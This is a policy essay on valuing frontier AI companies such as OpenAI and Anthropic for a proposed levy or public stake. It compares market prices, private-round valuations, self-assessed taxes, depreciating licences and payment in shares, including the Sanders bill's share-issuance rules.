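OpenAI has no daily market price, and its official valuation of $852 billion dates from March. It filed a confidential draft prospectus on 8 June 2026. Rolfes writes that later that month its advisers reportedly gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to try for $1 trillion. Management leaned toward waiting. Rolfes takes this as evidence that the public would have paid no more than the March valuation, reasoning that a company that could get $1 trillion would have taken it.

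The inference is reasonable, but it depends on press reports of a private conversation, and there are other reasons to delay. Rolfes mentions that the company expected better figures from its business customers by the end of the year. The delay does show how slowly a private valuation moves. When news of it spread, shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investor whose stock many people buy as a substitute for OpenAI shares, fell by as much as 13 percent in a day, while OpenAI's official valuation did not change.

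Private prices can also be inconsistent with each other. In July, OpenAI was valued at 34.1 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic at 20.5 times. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would have been worth about $513 billion. But Rolfes points out that OpenAI's $25 billion in revenue was net, while Anthropic's $47 billion was gross, which gives a higher figure for the same business. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by 30 percent to allow for this raises its ratio to about 29, which would make OpenAI worth about $733 billion. That is still $119 billion below the valuation investors paid, although OpenAI's admirers would say it deserves a higher ratio.

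SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the first of the group to list. In June it raised $75 billion by selling only about 4 percent of the company at $135 a share, which valued it at $1.77 trillion. The shares closed at $160.95 on the first day and reached $225.64 within three trading days, but by 23 June they had fallen to $147.11, 35 percent below the peak. In roughly a week, the company's value fell from about $2.95 trillion to $1.92 trillion, and a 5 percent levy would have fallen from $148 billion to $96 billion. By November the company was worth about $1.95 trillion, much closer to the June low than to the peak.

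SpaceX's share price is also a poor measure of what a frontier AI company is worth. SpaceX is mostly a rocket and satellite business, and xAI accounts for $250 billion of the total in Rolfes's table. A levy on AI companies based on that share price would tax the rockets and satellites too.

### How far private prices overstate value

The 100-share company's post-money valuation was 37 percent higher than its real value because the newest investor had better rights than everyone else. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured the same effect in 135 American unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They collected the financial terms of each share class from legal filings, took the price of the newest shares as correct, and used a model to value the other classes.

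Post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above the model's value, and in 14 companies they were more than 100 percent above it. Common shares were overvalued by 56 percent. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The overvaluation came from protections for recent investors. In 15 percent of the companies, these investors had a guaranteed return if the company listed, in 24 percent they could block a listing at a low price, and in 30 percent they ranked ahead of all other investors.

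If OpenAI were an average unicorn in this sense, its $852 billion valuation would fall to about $576 billion, and a 5 percent levy would be $29 billion instead of $43 billion. It may not be, because the unicorns behind that average were much smaller, and a company in high demand can refuse to give investors much protection. Forge lists Anthropic's May shares as having first claim on the proceeds of a sale, but only up to the amount invested. Preferred shares normally turn into common ones when a company lists, so this protection is worth little if a listing is close. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, four days after the round. Its $965 billion valuation was therefore probably much less inflated than a typical unicorn's.

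The model also assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares, so it can't detect a bubble in which they overpaid too.

Mutual funds offer a second check, since some hold shares in private companies and must report a value for them, called a mark, several times a year. A tax office could collect these marks for free. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that one closed-end fund values its Anthropic exposure at $134 million, about 18 percent of its assets.

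Funds value the same shares differently on the same date. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) examines how groups of funds set their marks, using the funds' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Groups with bigger private holdings or better access to information changed their marks more often when there was no public news, and their changes followed other groups' less closely. The value of their funds also jumped less when a company held its next funding round, which suggests that their marks were less likely to be out of date. A tax office would do better to use the marks of a few big holders than an average of everybody's.

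Funds also make the share-class mistake. In a later paper, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, in *Do investors overvalue startups?*, compared the marks on funds' junior shares with a model that allowed for every class's rights. The marks were 43 percent too high. The newest and most senior shares were worth 48 percent more than the junior ones, but funds gave the two almost the same value. Some funds held both kinds and marked them identically, which implied two values for the same company that were 37 percent apart. (The match with the 100-share company is a coincidence.)

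Yasuda, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) presented that research at a workshop and reported that the overvaluation was larger for junior shares bought in secondary trades, and smaller in companies that had recently raised money at a reduced price and in companies close to listing. These findings fit the ranking of prices above, except that they give reason not to treat a secondary trade as much better than a funding round.

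These percentages come from models, so a defender of market prices can reply that the models may be wrong and the buyers right. That is a fair objection to the exact figures, but the direction of the error is hard to dispute, because a share whose holder is repaid first can't be worth less than one whose holder isn't.

### The bank warrants

The US government has already had to price its own claims on companies. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury put public money into banks and in return received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. A warrant pays off if the shares rise above that price. When banks repaid the government, many also wanted to buy back their warrants, and the Treasury had to agree on a price with each of them.

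The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress set up to watch the rescue program, used a pricing model to check the first warrant sales. Three Harvard finance professors, including the Nobel laureate Robert Merton, reviewed the model and its assumptions. Eleven banks had bought back their warrants for 66 percent of the Panel's best estimate of their value, a shortfall of $10 million for the public.

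The Treasury received 66 percent of the warrants' estimated value, a shortfall of $10 million, so the warrants in these deals were worth only about $30 million in total. The Panel warned that they were a fraction of 1 percent of all the warrants and might not be typical. Its model also made no deduction for how hard the warrants would be to sell, which the Treasury did consider. The Panel's estimates were very uncertain. Elizabeth Warren, who chaired it, told Congress that the warrants the Treasury still held in July 2009 were worth at least $4.7 billion, and that the range of estimates depended particularly on how much the banks' share prices would swing in future.

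Still, the early sales had an obvious weakness because the bank was the only buyer. The Treasury later sold warrants in several larger banks at public auction. Bidders paid well above the Panel's estimate for the Bank of America warrants but well below it for Capital One's, so auctions didn't reliably bring in more than the model predicted. But they replaced an argument between the Treasury and one bank with an open sale, where anyone who thought the price too low could have bid more. An official embarrassed by a low auction price can at least point out that others declined to pay more.

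The banks were listed, so both sides could look up the price of the underlying shares every day, but their valuations of the warrants still differed by a third. The government could face a similar dispute if it sells a stake in an AI company back to the company.

### How a company can move its price

A company can change its funding-round price by changing one clause in the deal, without changing the business. Suppose the investor in the 100-share company gets ordinary shares, with no right to the first $100. Each share still receives $14 in the good future, but only 60 cents in the bad one, because all the shares split the $60. A sensible investor would pay the average, $7.30 a share, which makes the headline valuation $730 instead of $1,000. The example ignores the fact that the company also collects $27 less for the ten shares. Founders have usually wanted a high valuation, to impress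 customers and recruits. A tax would give them a reason to want a low one, so their past behavior is weak evidence of which way they would push the valuation under a tax.

A company can choose the date just as easily. A rule that uses the latest round would have valued Anthropic at $380 billion on 27 May and $965 billion the next day, and a company that knew about the tax could have delayed the round until after the tax date. Waiting could also avoid the tax on the money raised. At 5 percent, the $118 billion that Anthropic received in November would have added about $5.9 billion to a levy just after the sale, and nothing to a levy just before it. OpenAI shows that a company with plenty of cash can put off a public price for a year or more.

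Suppliers are a subtler problem, because they can profit from an investment even if the shares are worth less than they paid. Suppose a chip maker makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of chips it sells. It buys $1 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the $1 billion on chips that it wouldn't otherwise have bought. The chip maker makes $500 million on the sale, so it profits overall if the shares are worth more than $500 million. It can therefore pay nearly twice as much for them as an ordinary investor would.

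Several of Anthropic's shareholders are in this position. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Google invested about $10 billion, and the financing Anthropic could later request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC also bought shares in the same private sale. Amazon has a credit line for Anthropic that opens as Amazon delivers computing power, according to capefearadvisors, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

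None of this proves that the offer price was too high. The suppliers paid the same $83 as everyone else and provided only about a fifth of the money, while public investors who don't sell chips bought $93.5 billion of shares. The worry is stronger for a private round, where one or two suppliers might set the price alone. Large holders may also prefer a high price because it raises the value of their stakes on their books. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

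The easiest weakness to exploit in a listed company is a thin float, meaning that only a small part of its shares can be traded. Anthropic sold the public 1.127 billion shares, about 6 percent of the 18 billion reported in the press. By 12:17 on the first day, less than an hour into trading, 312 million shares had changed hands. A modest number of eager or frightened traders can therefore set the price of all the shares. The company can influence the float through the size of the offering and the agreements that stop insiders from selling for some months. It can also time good and bad news around the valuation date.

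### Remedies

The simplest protection against an unusual price on one day is to average prices over several days. American estate tax uses the midpoint between a share's highest and lowest prices on the day of death, but a single day is too short for a newly listed AI company. The four Anthropic closes in the table average about $103, which would make the company worth $1.86 trillion and the levy $93 billion. Using only one of those closes would have put the levy anywhere from $80 billion to $109 billion, depending on the day. Averaging over several months would be better, since a company would then have to keep its price down for months rather than an afternoon.

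An average price lags behind the current one, however. If a company's value doubles steadily over a year, its average for the last six months is 12.5 percent below the current price. Owners would welcome this lag in a boom but complain in a crash, when they would be taxed on wealth they no longer had. A newly listed company also lacks six months of prices to average. Proposition 40's valuation date of 31 December 2026 would have come six weeks after Anthropic's first trade.

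For a private company, the price needs an adjustment for share classes. The law could require the company to file the terms of each class, and an official could run the kind of calculation that Gornall and Strebulaev did. This brings back some of the assessor's work, because the official would have to guess how widely the company's value could swing and how soon it will list or be sold. But the dispute would be narrower because everyone would start from the same price. After a listing, the problem mostly goes away. Anthropic's voting and non-voting shares have the same rights to money, so they can be valued alike.

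The most ambitious remedy is for the state to create a market price itself. It would take a small fraction of the company's shares as part of the tax, auction them on a date the company couldn't choose, and use the result to value the rest. At the March valuation, 0.1% of OpenAI would be worth about $850 million, enough to attract serious bidders. If the auctioned shares are common shares, most of the share-class problem disappears, since founders and staff hold the same kind.

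An owner who faces a tax wants a low auction price but can't lower it by bidding. They would have to keep other bidders away, for example by releasing as little information as possible or threatening to refuse to register the new shareholders. The law would therefore need to require published accounts, as in an IPO, and let the buyers resell freely. An auction works less well when the government is buying a stake, because the owner then wants a high price and can get it cheaply. A friend of the company could bid double its value for the tenth of a percent and lose around $850 million, while the government would overpay by about $43 billion for a 5 percent stake.

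## The case for letting owners declare the value

Owners usually know more about their companies than assessors or outside investors do, and a tax gives them a reason to withhold what they know. Under self-assessed valuation, the owner names a price, pays tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. An owner who names a low price to reduce the tax therefore risks having to sell the company for less than it is worth.

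The economist Arnold Harberger presented the idea at a conference in Santiago in 1962, as a property tax that countries with weak tax offices could collect. The law professor Saul Levmore developed it in 1982, also mainly to raise revenue. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, extended it to almost all property, including shares in corporations. Their main aim is to move property to people who would make more of it. They argue that an owner who can refuse every offer will hold out for too much, so land, radio frequencies and companies stay with people who make less of them than others would. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner gives the example of a homeowner who declares a value of one cent, and warns that someone will "buy your house from under you".

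The best argument for self-assessment of frontier AI companies is that it makes owners consistent. A company can tell investors that it is worth $852 billion while a founder's appraiser gives the tax office a much lower figure. Under self-assessment, an owner who declares a value of $300 billion is offering to sell at that price. As with a market price, officials don't have to choose between rival forecasts or give their own opinion of what the company is worth.

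### What an owner will declare

Suppose the company is worth v to its owner, who declares a price p and pays tax at a rate t. S(p) is the probability that a buyer takes the company at that price before the next declaration. The owner then picks the p that makes this as large as possible:

−t × p + S(p) × (p − v)

The owner's payoff is the expected gain or loss from a forced sale, minus the tax. If the tax rate is t, raising the declared price p by a dollar adds t dollars in tax. It also brings in an extra dollar if a sale happens, which is worth S(p) dollars on average, where S(p) is the chance of a sale at that price. The higher price puts off a few buyers, but an owner who has declared the true value v loses nothing when that happens, because the company and the money are worth the same to them. Only the extra tax and the extra sale proceeds matter at that point. They cancel out when t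 = S(v), so declaring the true value is best when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that value.

Posner and Weyl illustrate this with a tax rate and a yearly chance of sale that are both 30 percent. Adding $100 to the declared price then raises the owner's expected proceeds from a sale by $30 and the tax by $30. The owner overstates the value if the tax rate is lower than the chance of a sale and understates it if the rate is higher. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017) treats the owner's choice like a monopolist's choice of price.

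Now take a company worth $1,000 billion to its owner and a tax of 5 percent. A serious buyer appears during the year with probability L, and that buyer's own valuation is equally likely to be anything from $600 billion to $1,400 billion. Between those two prices, in billions, the chance of a sale is S(p) = L × (1,400 − p) ÷ 800. The best declaration in that range is

p = 1,200 − 400 × (t ÷ L)

| Chance that a buyer appears (L) | Chance of a sale at the true value | Best declaration | Tax |
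|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $1,100 billion | $55 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| 5% | 2.5% | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 2% | 1% | Zero | Zero |

When L is 2 percent, the formula gives a declaration of $200 billion, but it doesn't apply below $600 billion, where any buyer who appears will accept the price. In that range, each extra dollar declared adds 5 cents of tax and only 2 cents of expected sale proceeds, so the owner declares zero. That carries a 2 percent risk of losing a $1,000 billion company, an expected loss of $20 billion, compared with $50 billion in tax on an honest declaration.

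The owner's best price also drops suddenly, from about $775 billion when L is slightly above 4.7 percent to zero when L is slightly below it. A government that misjudged the market for such companies by a fraction of a percentage point could collect no tax.

In practice, no owner would declare zero, because a trillion-dollar company offered for nothing would attract many buyers and L would rise above 2 percent. But a frontier AI company still resembles the last row of the table, because few buyers could pay anything near its value and the law would stop many of those. Buying all of Anthropic at November's offer price would have cost about sixteen times what the public paid in the biggest IPO ever. The buyers that could attempt a purchase of that size are mostly big technology firms, which antitrust authorities would investigate, and foreign state funds, which would face a national-security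 review. A lower price makes a purchase easier to finance but doesn't make regulators more willing to allow it. The owner could therefore declare much less than the company is worth and rely on the government to keep buyers away.

The few buyers might also cooperate with the owner. Several of Anthropic's largest potential buyers are already its shareholders and suppliers. Posner and Weyl concede that when there is only one plausible buyer, the two have a reason to agree on a low declaration and share the tax they save. They think such deals are unstable, because the buyer can break the agreement and take the company at the low price. But at a 5 percent rate, declaring $200 billion instead of $1,000 billion would save $40 billion, which is enough to make many such deals worth keeping.

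The obvious fix is a lower tax. If L is 2 percent, a rate of 1 percent makes declaring the true value the owner's best choice again, but the tax then raises $10 billion instead of $50 billion. In the calculations Posner and Weyl rely on, about 7 percent of business assets change hands each year, and a rate of 2.5 percent is close to ideal after accounting for investment. Those figures cover factories and equipment, which have many possible buyers. Among the frontier AI companies, xAI has changed hands, but the buyer was SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controlled. Matching the rate to the chance of a sale is even harder for a one-time levy, because a 5 percent rate works only with a 5 percent chance of a sale during the few months the law keeps the offer open.

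### Where governments have tried it

Ancient Athens had a rule of this kind. The city made rich citizens pay for warships and festivals, and a man who thought someone richer should pay instead could challenge him to take over the duty or swap estates. If the other man refused both, a jury decided who would pay. Historians disagree about whether anyone ever completed a swap. *Against Phaenippus*, a court speech that survives among the works of Demosthenes, suggests one reason swaps may have been difficult. The challenger complains that Phaenippus kept removing grain and timber from his estate after the procedure had begun.

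Denmark used a simpler version for the toll on ships passing through the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Captains declared the value of their cargo and paid 1 to 2 percent of it, and the Crown could buy the cargo at the declared value. Grain and cloth were easy to resell, so the Crown's threat to buy was believable.

New Zealand's land tax of 1891 let a landowner who disputed the official valuation tell the government to accept the owner's figure or buy the land at that price. The trustees of the Cheviot estate, about 34,000 hectares of sheep country, did so, and in 1893 the government bought the estate for roughly £260,000 and divided it into farms. The purchase is good evidence that a state will sometimes buy at the owner's figure. But the government already wanted land for small farmers, and it knew how to divide up a sheep run.

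Taiwan ran the longest trial, from 1954 to 1977. It used a version of a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted owners to report the value of their land and the state to tax it on that basis, with a right to buy at the reported value (Taiwan Today, 1951). *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) found that most owners declared less than the market value. This was rational because the chance that the state would take their land was far below the tax rate. Chang later summarized his Taiwan research as showing "systematic under-compensation" of owners whose land the state took, which suggests that those owners lost money.

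These owners behaved as the formula predicts when t is much larger than S(v). Taiwan Today reported that a later version of the statute taxed most land at 1.5 to 7 percent and brought back an official assessment as a check. If an owner declared at least 20 percent less than the assessment, the government could either buy at the declared price or tax the owner on the assessed value. An owner with land assessed at $100 could therefore safely declare $81. Declaring $50 would usually have meant paying tax on $100, the same as an honest owner. Valuations again came mainly from the assessor, and Taiwan's official values weren't reliable either. *The protection of property rights through compensation* reports that tax values there were well below market prices until officials raised them shortly before a taking.

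Defenders can fairly answer that Taiwan never tried the full idea, because only the state could buy. Under Posner and Weyl's rule, any private buyer can force a sale, and a developer who sees a bargain has more reason to act than an official with a fixed budget. That may be enough for city land, but it helps less with a company that only a handful of firms could afford, most of which would need the same government's permission to buy.

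Richard Epstein's *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* (2014) points out that, despite academic enthusiasm, nobody had tried such a system in any active real estate market, even as an experiment. There doesn't seem to be a laboratory experiment on the full tax either. The nearest tests use the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method, in which people name the lowest price they would accept for an object and a random draw produces an offer. If the offer is higher, they sell at the offer, not at the price they named, so it is always best for them to name their true minimum.

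*The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (Späth 2023) reports such a test, run in Potsdam with offers worth at most one euro and adapted from a design that Timothy Cason and Charles Plott published in 2014. Cason and Plott's subjects held a card that they could exchange for $2, so the right answer was $2, but only about one in six gave it on their first try. A founder with billions at stake would hire advisers and do better. But an owner under self-assessment faces a harder problem than those subjects did, because the best answer depends on how likely a buyer is, which the owner has to guess.

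### Selling a slice instead of the company

A government can avoid the shortage of buyers by putting only part of the company up for sale. Any investor could buy a fixed fraction s of the company at the declared price, and the company would have to open its accounts to bidders and let buyers resell their shares. If the tax rate is t, then for each dollar the owner understates the company's value, they save t in tax and lose s on the shares sold. Understating the value therefore loses the owner money only if s is larger than t.

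If the owner of the same $1,000 billion company declares a value of $200 billion, the lie saves $40 billion under a 5 percent tax. If investors can buy 1 percent of the company at the declared value, the owner loses $8 billion on the sale and comes out $32 billion ahead. If they can buy 6 percent, the owner loses $48 billion and would have done better to tell the truth. If investors use the option only half the time, the slice has to be larger than 10 percent for the lie to lose money on average.

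If the state is the buyer and the slice it can buy equals the tax rate, an owner who declares a value of zero gives up 5 percent of the shares for nothing, which amounts to paying the tax in shares. An owner who declares the true value pays the same amount in cash. This may be the variant's most useful feature, because a company with no cash could choose to pay in shares without anyone having to value them.

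A 6 percent slice of a trillion-dollar company costs $60 billion, and Anthropic's IPO showed that investors can supply that much. The purchase must be optional, however. If the state had to buy the slice at any price, the owner would declare an absurdly high value and collect 6 cents from the sale for every 5 cents of tax. Buyers of a slice also get no control, so the owner can safely leave the value of control out of the declaration. The option to buy a slice would be most useful for an unlisted company such as OpenAI, and adds almost nothing for a listed company, since anyone can already buy its shares.

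A buy-or-sell clause gives the other side more power, because one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. Suppose the government already holds 5 percent of the same company and can either buy another 5 percent or sell its stake to the owner at the price the owner names. If the owner names $1,200 billion, the government sells shares worth $50 billion for $60 billion. If the owner names $800 billion, the government buys shares worth $50 billion for $40 billion. The owner loses $10 billion either way, so it does best by naming the true value. Unlike a tax, the clause makes overstating the value as costly as understating it. That would help in a negotiated purchase, where the owner wants a high figure.

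Letting the owner declare the value works only if the government knows roughly what the company is worth. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, but officials think it is worth $700 billion, and the owner finds out. The owner declares $710 billion, officials sell a 5% stake at that price, and the owner gets $50 billion of shares for $35.5 billion. The government loses money under this rule when its information is poor, and poor information was its reason for asking the owner.

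Posner and Weyl describe a fairer version for partners who are splitting up. Both bid for the company, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the average of the two bids. If one partner owns 60 percent and expects to win 60 percent of the time, a higher bid means paying more for the other 40 percent when they win and receiving more for their own 60 percent when they lose. These effects cancel out, since 60 percent of 40 and 40 percent of 60 are both 24, so the partner gains nothing by bidding falsely. For a government that owns 5 percent, the same balance would require it to win 5 percent of the time and be ready to run a frontier AI company when it did.

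*Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions* (2019) reports an experiment on auctions of this family, run in 12 sessions at Texas A&M University in 2016. Two players divided two items by bidding. In some rounds, one item was worth 100 points to both, and the other was worth 250 to one player and 450 to the other. When the winner's or the loser's bid set the compensation, the results favored one side, as theory had predicted. Averaging the bids removed this bias, but the item went to the player who valued it more less reliably than when the winner's bid set the price. Students playing for 10 cents a point are very different from a government and a founder, but the result suggests that a rule can be fair on average and still give the company to the wrong owner.

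For listed companies, Posner and Weyl suggest that each shareholder set a price for every share they hold, with higher prices for the later ones. A shareholder with three Anthropic shares might list them at $121, $150 and $200. An investor who wants up to a third of the company pays about $121 a share, and one who wants all of it pays an average of $157. The tax then covers the value of control, which a stock-market price misses. But a small shareholder's third price matters only if someone buys the entire company, and it almost never affects whether that happens, so the shareholder loses little by getting it wrong. Posner and Weyl accept in a footnote that the tax is "unlikely to be very effective in practice" in such cases unless the rate is exactly right, and they would add a shareholder vote.

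### The depreciating licence

In *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang (2021) keep partial ownership but replace the declaration with an auction. A depreciating licence lasts forever, but the holder's share of it shrinks. At regular intervals the government creates a new ownership share, say 5 percent, and the current holder and any rivals bid for the whole licence. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

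If the holder bids $1,100 billion and a rival bids $900 billion, the holder keeps the licence and pays the government 5 percent of the rival's bid, or $45 billion. If the rival bids $1,200 billion instead, the rival wins and pays $1,100 billion, of which $1,045 billion goes to the old holder and $55 billion to the government.

The holder still bids too high, hoping to be bought out at a good price. For the company in the table, the holder's best bid is about $1,195 billion however rarely a rival appears, so the declaration no longer falls to zero when buyers are scarce. The government's revenue falls instead, because without a rival there is no second bid to set the holder's payment. If a rival appears in 2 percent of years, the average yearly payment is about $1 billion.

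Weyl and Zhang had natural resources in mind. They prove that some shrinkage of the owner's share is always better for the economy than permanent ownership or a pure rental, because a small reduction hardly affects investment but makes it noticeably easier for a better user to take over. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang propose a shrinking share for radio frequencies, where industry groups had complained that three-year licences were too short to recover the cost of a network.

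The licence fits AI companies poorly, for reasons that Weyl and Zhang mention. Their model assumes new bidders each time, and they say it isn't clear that the analysis holds when the same few buyers keep meeting. They also designed the licence for things that only one party can use at once, such as a radio frequency. A trained model is a file, so the old owner could keep a copy. A government could attach such a licence to something scarce that an AI company needs, such as public land for data centers, but that would charge for the land and reveal little about the company's value.

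### Investment, security and hostile buyers

An annual tax on declared value takes part of the return on every improvement. Posner and Weyl describe an owner who could spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value by $100,000. A 30 percent tax would leave the owner $70,000 of the gain, which is less than the improvement costs, so the owner wouldn't make it. A 10 percent tax would leave $90,000, and the owner would go ahead. Posner and Weyl argue that when the chance of a sale is 30 percent, cutting the tax from 30 to 10 percent keeps five-ninths of the benefit of easier sales and leaves only one-ninth of the damage to investment.

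A recurring levy takes the most from investments that pay off far in the future. Weyl and Zhang show that with a depreciating licence, the holder keeps only a fraction (1 − τ)^(n+1) of the value of an investment that pays off n periods later, where τ is the share the government takes each period. If the payoff is ten years away, the holder keeps 76 percent at a yearly rate of 2.5 percent, 57 percent at 5 percent, and 45 percent at 7 percent. Frontier AI companies are spending heavily now for profits that may be a decade away. Posner and Weyl themselves say that advanced machinery, corporate reputations and much intellectual property should have a lower rate than other assets because their value depends on constant investment, and an AI company consists almost entirely of such assets. A single levy does much less harm, provided that investors believe the government won't repeat it.

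The security objection is that anyone can accept a standing offer, including a hostile government or a careless buyer. Posner and Weyl consider a rich person who buys a poorer enemy's jewelry out of spite, and reply that the owner chose the price and so should feel fully compensated. That is a reasonable answer for jewelry, but if a dangerous model is sold to someone who would misuse it, the price compensates only the seller and not the people put at risk.

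The government can screen buyers, but it then has to accept either less accurate declarations or less revenue. If screening halves the chance of a buyer from 10 percent to 5 percent, the owner in the example lowers the declaration from $1,000 billion to $800 billion. Halving the tax rate to 2.5 percent would bring the declaration back to an honest $1,000 billion, but the tax would raise $25 billion instead of $50 billion.

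Buyers also need to inspect a company before they buy it. Posner and Weyl suggest letting them freeze the price during an inspection in exchange for a nonrefundable payment of perhaps 1 percent of that price, which is $10 billion for a trillion-dollar company. A competitor that spends tens of billions a year on research might pay that much just to see another company's research, so the inspection could be a security risk even if no sale followed.

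A declared price can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and late May 2026. If its owners had declared the February figure for a full year, anyone with the money could have forced them to sell in May for less than half of what the company was worth. Posner and Weyl would let owners change their price at any time, except while a buyer was inspecting, and delay the handover for a year or two to limit disruption. Frequent price changes would help, but owners of a company that can double in value within months would still declare more than it was worth, as insurance, and pay tax on the difference.

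Many critics dislike the forced sale itself. A review of Posner and Weyl's *Radical Markets* published by the Cato Institute calls the rule "horrific" and says that owners of stocks and cars have little monopoly power to remove, because those goods have close substitutes. Fennell (2019), in *Property Attachments*, objects that the tax would put everyone's belongings "perpetually on the block". Her opposition is more surprising because she has called full ownership of city land obsolete, an argument that *In Defense of the Fee Simple* tries to refute along with Posner and Weyl's. Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability* replies that the law has long used two extremes, an absolute right to refuse and a right only to compensation. A self-set price would fall somewhere between them.

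Founders' attachment to their company can raise their tax. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) describes the tax as making people who would demand a high price live with valuations based on what buyers would pay. Suppose the founders wouldn't sell for less than $2,000 billion because they care about controlling the technology, while no buyer would pay more than $1,400 billion. If there is a 10 percent chance that a buyer appears, the founders do best to declare $1,400 billion, just enough to avoid a sale, and pay $70 billion a year in tax. An owner who cared only about money would declare $1,000 billion and pay $50 billion. Some voters might think it fair to charge founders the extra $20 billion a year for keeping control of a powerful technology. But this charge would fall most heavily on founders who refuse to sell because they distrust the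 likely buyers.

Founders could also protect themselves by making the company unattractive to buyers. Posner and Weyl point out that when the tax rate is below the chance of a sale, owners declare more than their true value and are glad to be bought out, so they would not want to sabotage the sale. For a frontier AI company the tax rate would probably be above the chance of a sale, so the owner would want to scare buyers away. Posner and Weyl would let the law prohibit flagrant sabotage, but it is much harder to prohibit staff from threatening to quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A buyer who forced a sale could get the model weights and the computing contracts but few of the people who knew how to build the next model. If buyers expect that, the owner can declare a low price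 with little risk.

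## The case for taking shares or waiting

A government can also avoid having to estimate a company's value. Assessors, investors and owners can each misjudge a frontier AI company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, and any error makes a cash tax on that value too high or too low. If the government takes 5 percent of the shares instead, it gets 5 percent of whatever the company turns out to be worth. If it waits until the owners sell, it can charge a percentage of the sale price.

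### Shares instead of cash

*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2021) proposed an annual tax of 0.2 percent on the value of listed companies and large private ones in the G20 countries. A company could pay in cash or in newly issued shares, which the government would sell. Saez and Zucman argue that, for private companies, the option to pay in shares makes any uncertainty about the value "irrelevant".

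If a company can choose whether to pay the tax in cash or in shares, the share option protects it when officials value it too high, but does not protect the public when they value it too low. Suppose the tax is 0.2 percent and the company is worth $1,000 billion, so it should pay $2 billion. If officials value it at $500 billion, it can pay $1 billion in cash. If they value it at $2,000 billion, the cash tax is $4 billion, so it pays with 0.2 percent of its shares, which are worth $2 billion. The public never gets more than the right amount, and it gets less whenever the valuation is too low. Requiring unlisted companies to pay in shares would fix this.

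The state would sell its shares quickly under this plan, so it would gain money but little influence. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, instead proposes a single levy on companies that make generative AI, paid in shares. A public fund would keep the shares so that the public has a say in how the companies behave. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, write that the Sanders bill took up their framework. The bill went further than *Sharing the Algorithm*, which did not envision a controlling stake.

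The article describes three kinds of shares the government could take. It could take the same mix of shares the company already has, which is simple, and other holders of those shares would have their own reasons to protect their value. It could make the company put its AI business in a separate entity and take shares in that, which leaves the company's other businesses alone but gives insiders more room to manipulate the entity's value. Or it could create a new kind of share with board seats or a right to profits. The Sanders bill copies the existing mix and also forces companies to split off their AI business.

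### How the Sanders bill would collect half

A company with 100 shares can't give the Treasury half of itself by issuing 50 new ones, because the Treasury would then own 50 of 150, or a third. It has to issue 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. In general, if a company has N shares and the government is to hold a fraction s afterwards, the company must issue

N × s ÷ (1 − s)

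To give the public a half stake through new shares, a company must issue shares equal to 100 percent of those that already exist. For a 5 percent stake, the size in The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), the figure is 5.26 percent. Issuing new shares dilutes every existing holder. If one shareholder donated existing shares instead, only the donor's stake would shrink.

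The bill's text, published by the U.S. Senate, requires the company to issue the new shares in exact proportion to each class. A company with 80 common and 20 preferred shares would hand over 80 new common and 20 new preferred shares. It would have to do this even if its charter limited the number of shares or required a shareholder vote.

Sanders calls the levy one-time, but for each share the company later sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. This would make raising money expensive. Suppose that after the levy a company is worth $1,000 billion, half of it privately owned. It sells $100 billion of new shares to build data centers that add $150 billion to its value.

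| Holder | Before the sale | After, with matching shares for the fund | After, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private shareholders | $500 billion | $475 billion | $525 billion |
| Public fund | $500 billion | $575 billion | $525 billion |
| New investors | | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The data centers are a good investment, but the private shareholders lose $25 billion on them. Those shareholders would break even only if the $100 billion added $200 billion of value. The new investors don't share this loss, because they expect the matching issue and pay less per share. Without the rule, the fund would still gain $25 billion, but its holding would fall to about 46 percent. The rule therefore protects the fund's votes at the private shareholders' expense. An ordinary investor who wants to keep the same percentage buys part of each new issue at the same price as other buyers,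 and the fund could do that if it had cash.

This is a large cost for frontier AI companies. Anthropic raised about $183 billion between its May funding round and its IPO. If the bill had applied, the company would have had to give the fund another $183 billion of shares.

The bill would also stop a company from shrinking the levy by buying back its own shares. If a company with 100 shares bought back 20, the Treasury would still count 100. But the company would then issue 100 new shares to the Treasury, giving it 56 percent of the 180 total, above the bill's stated target of 50 percent. The bill sets no cutoff date for past buybacks, so the Treasury would have to choose one.

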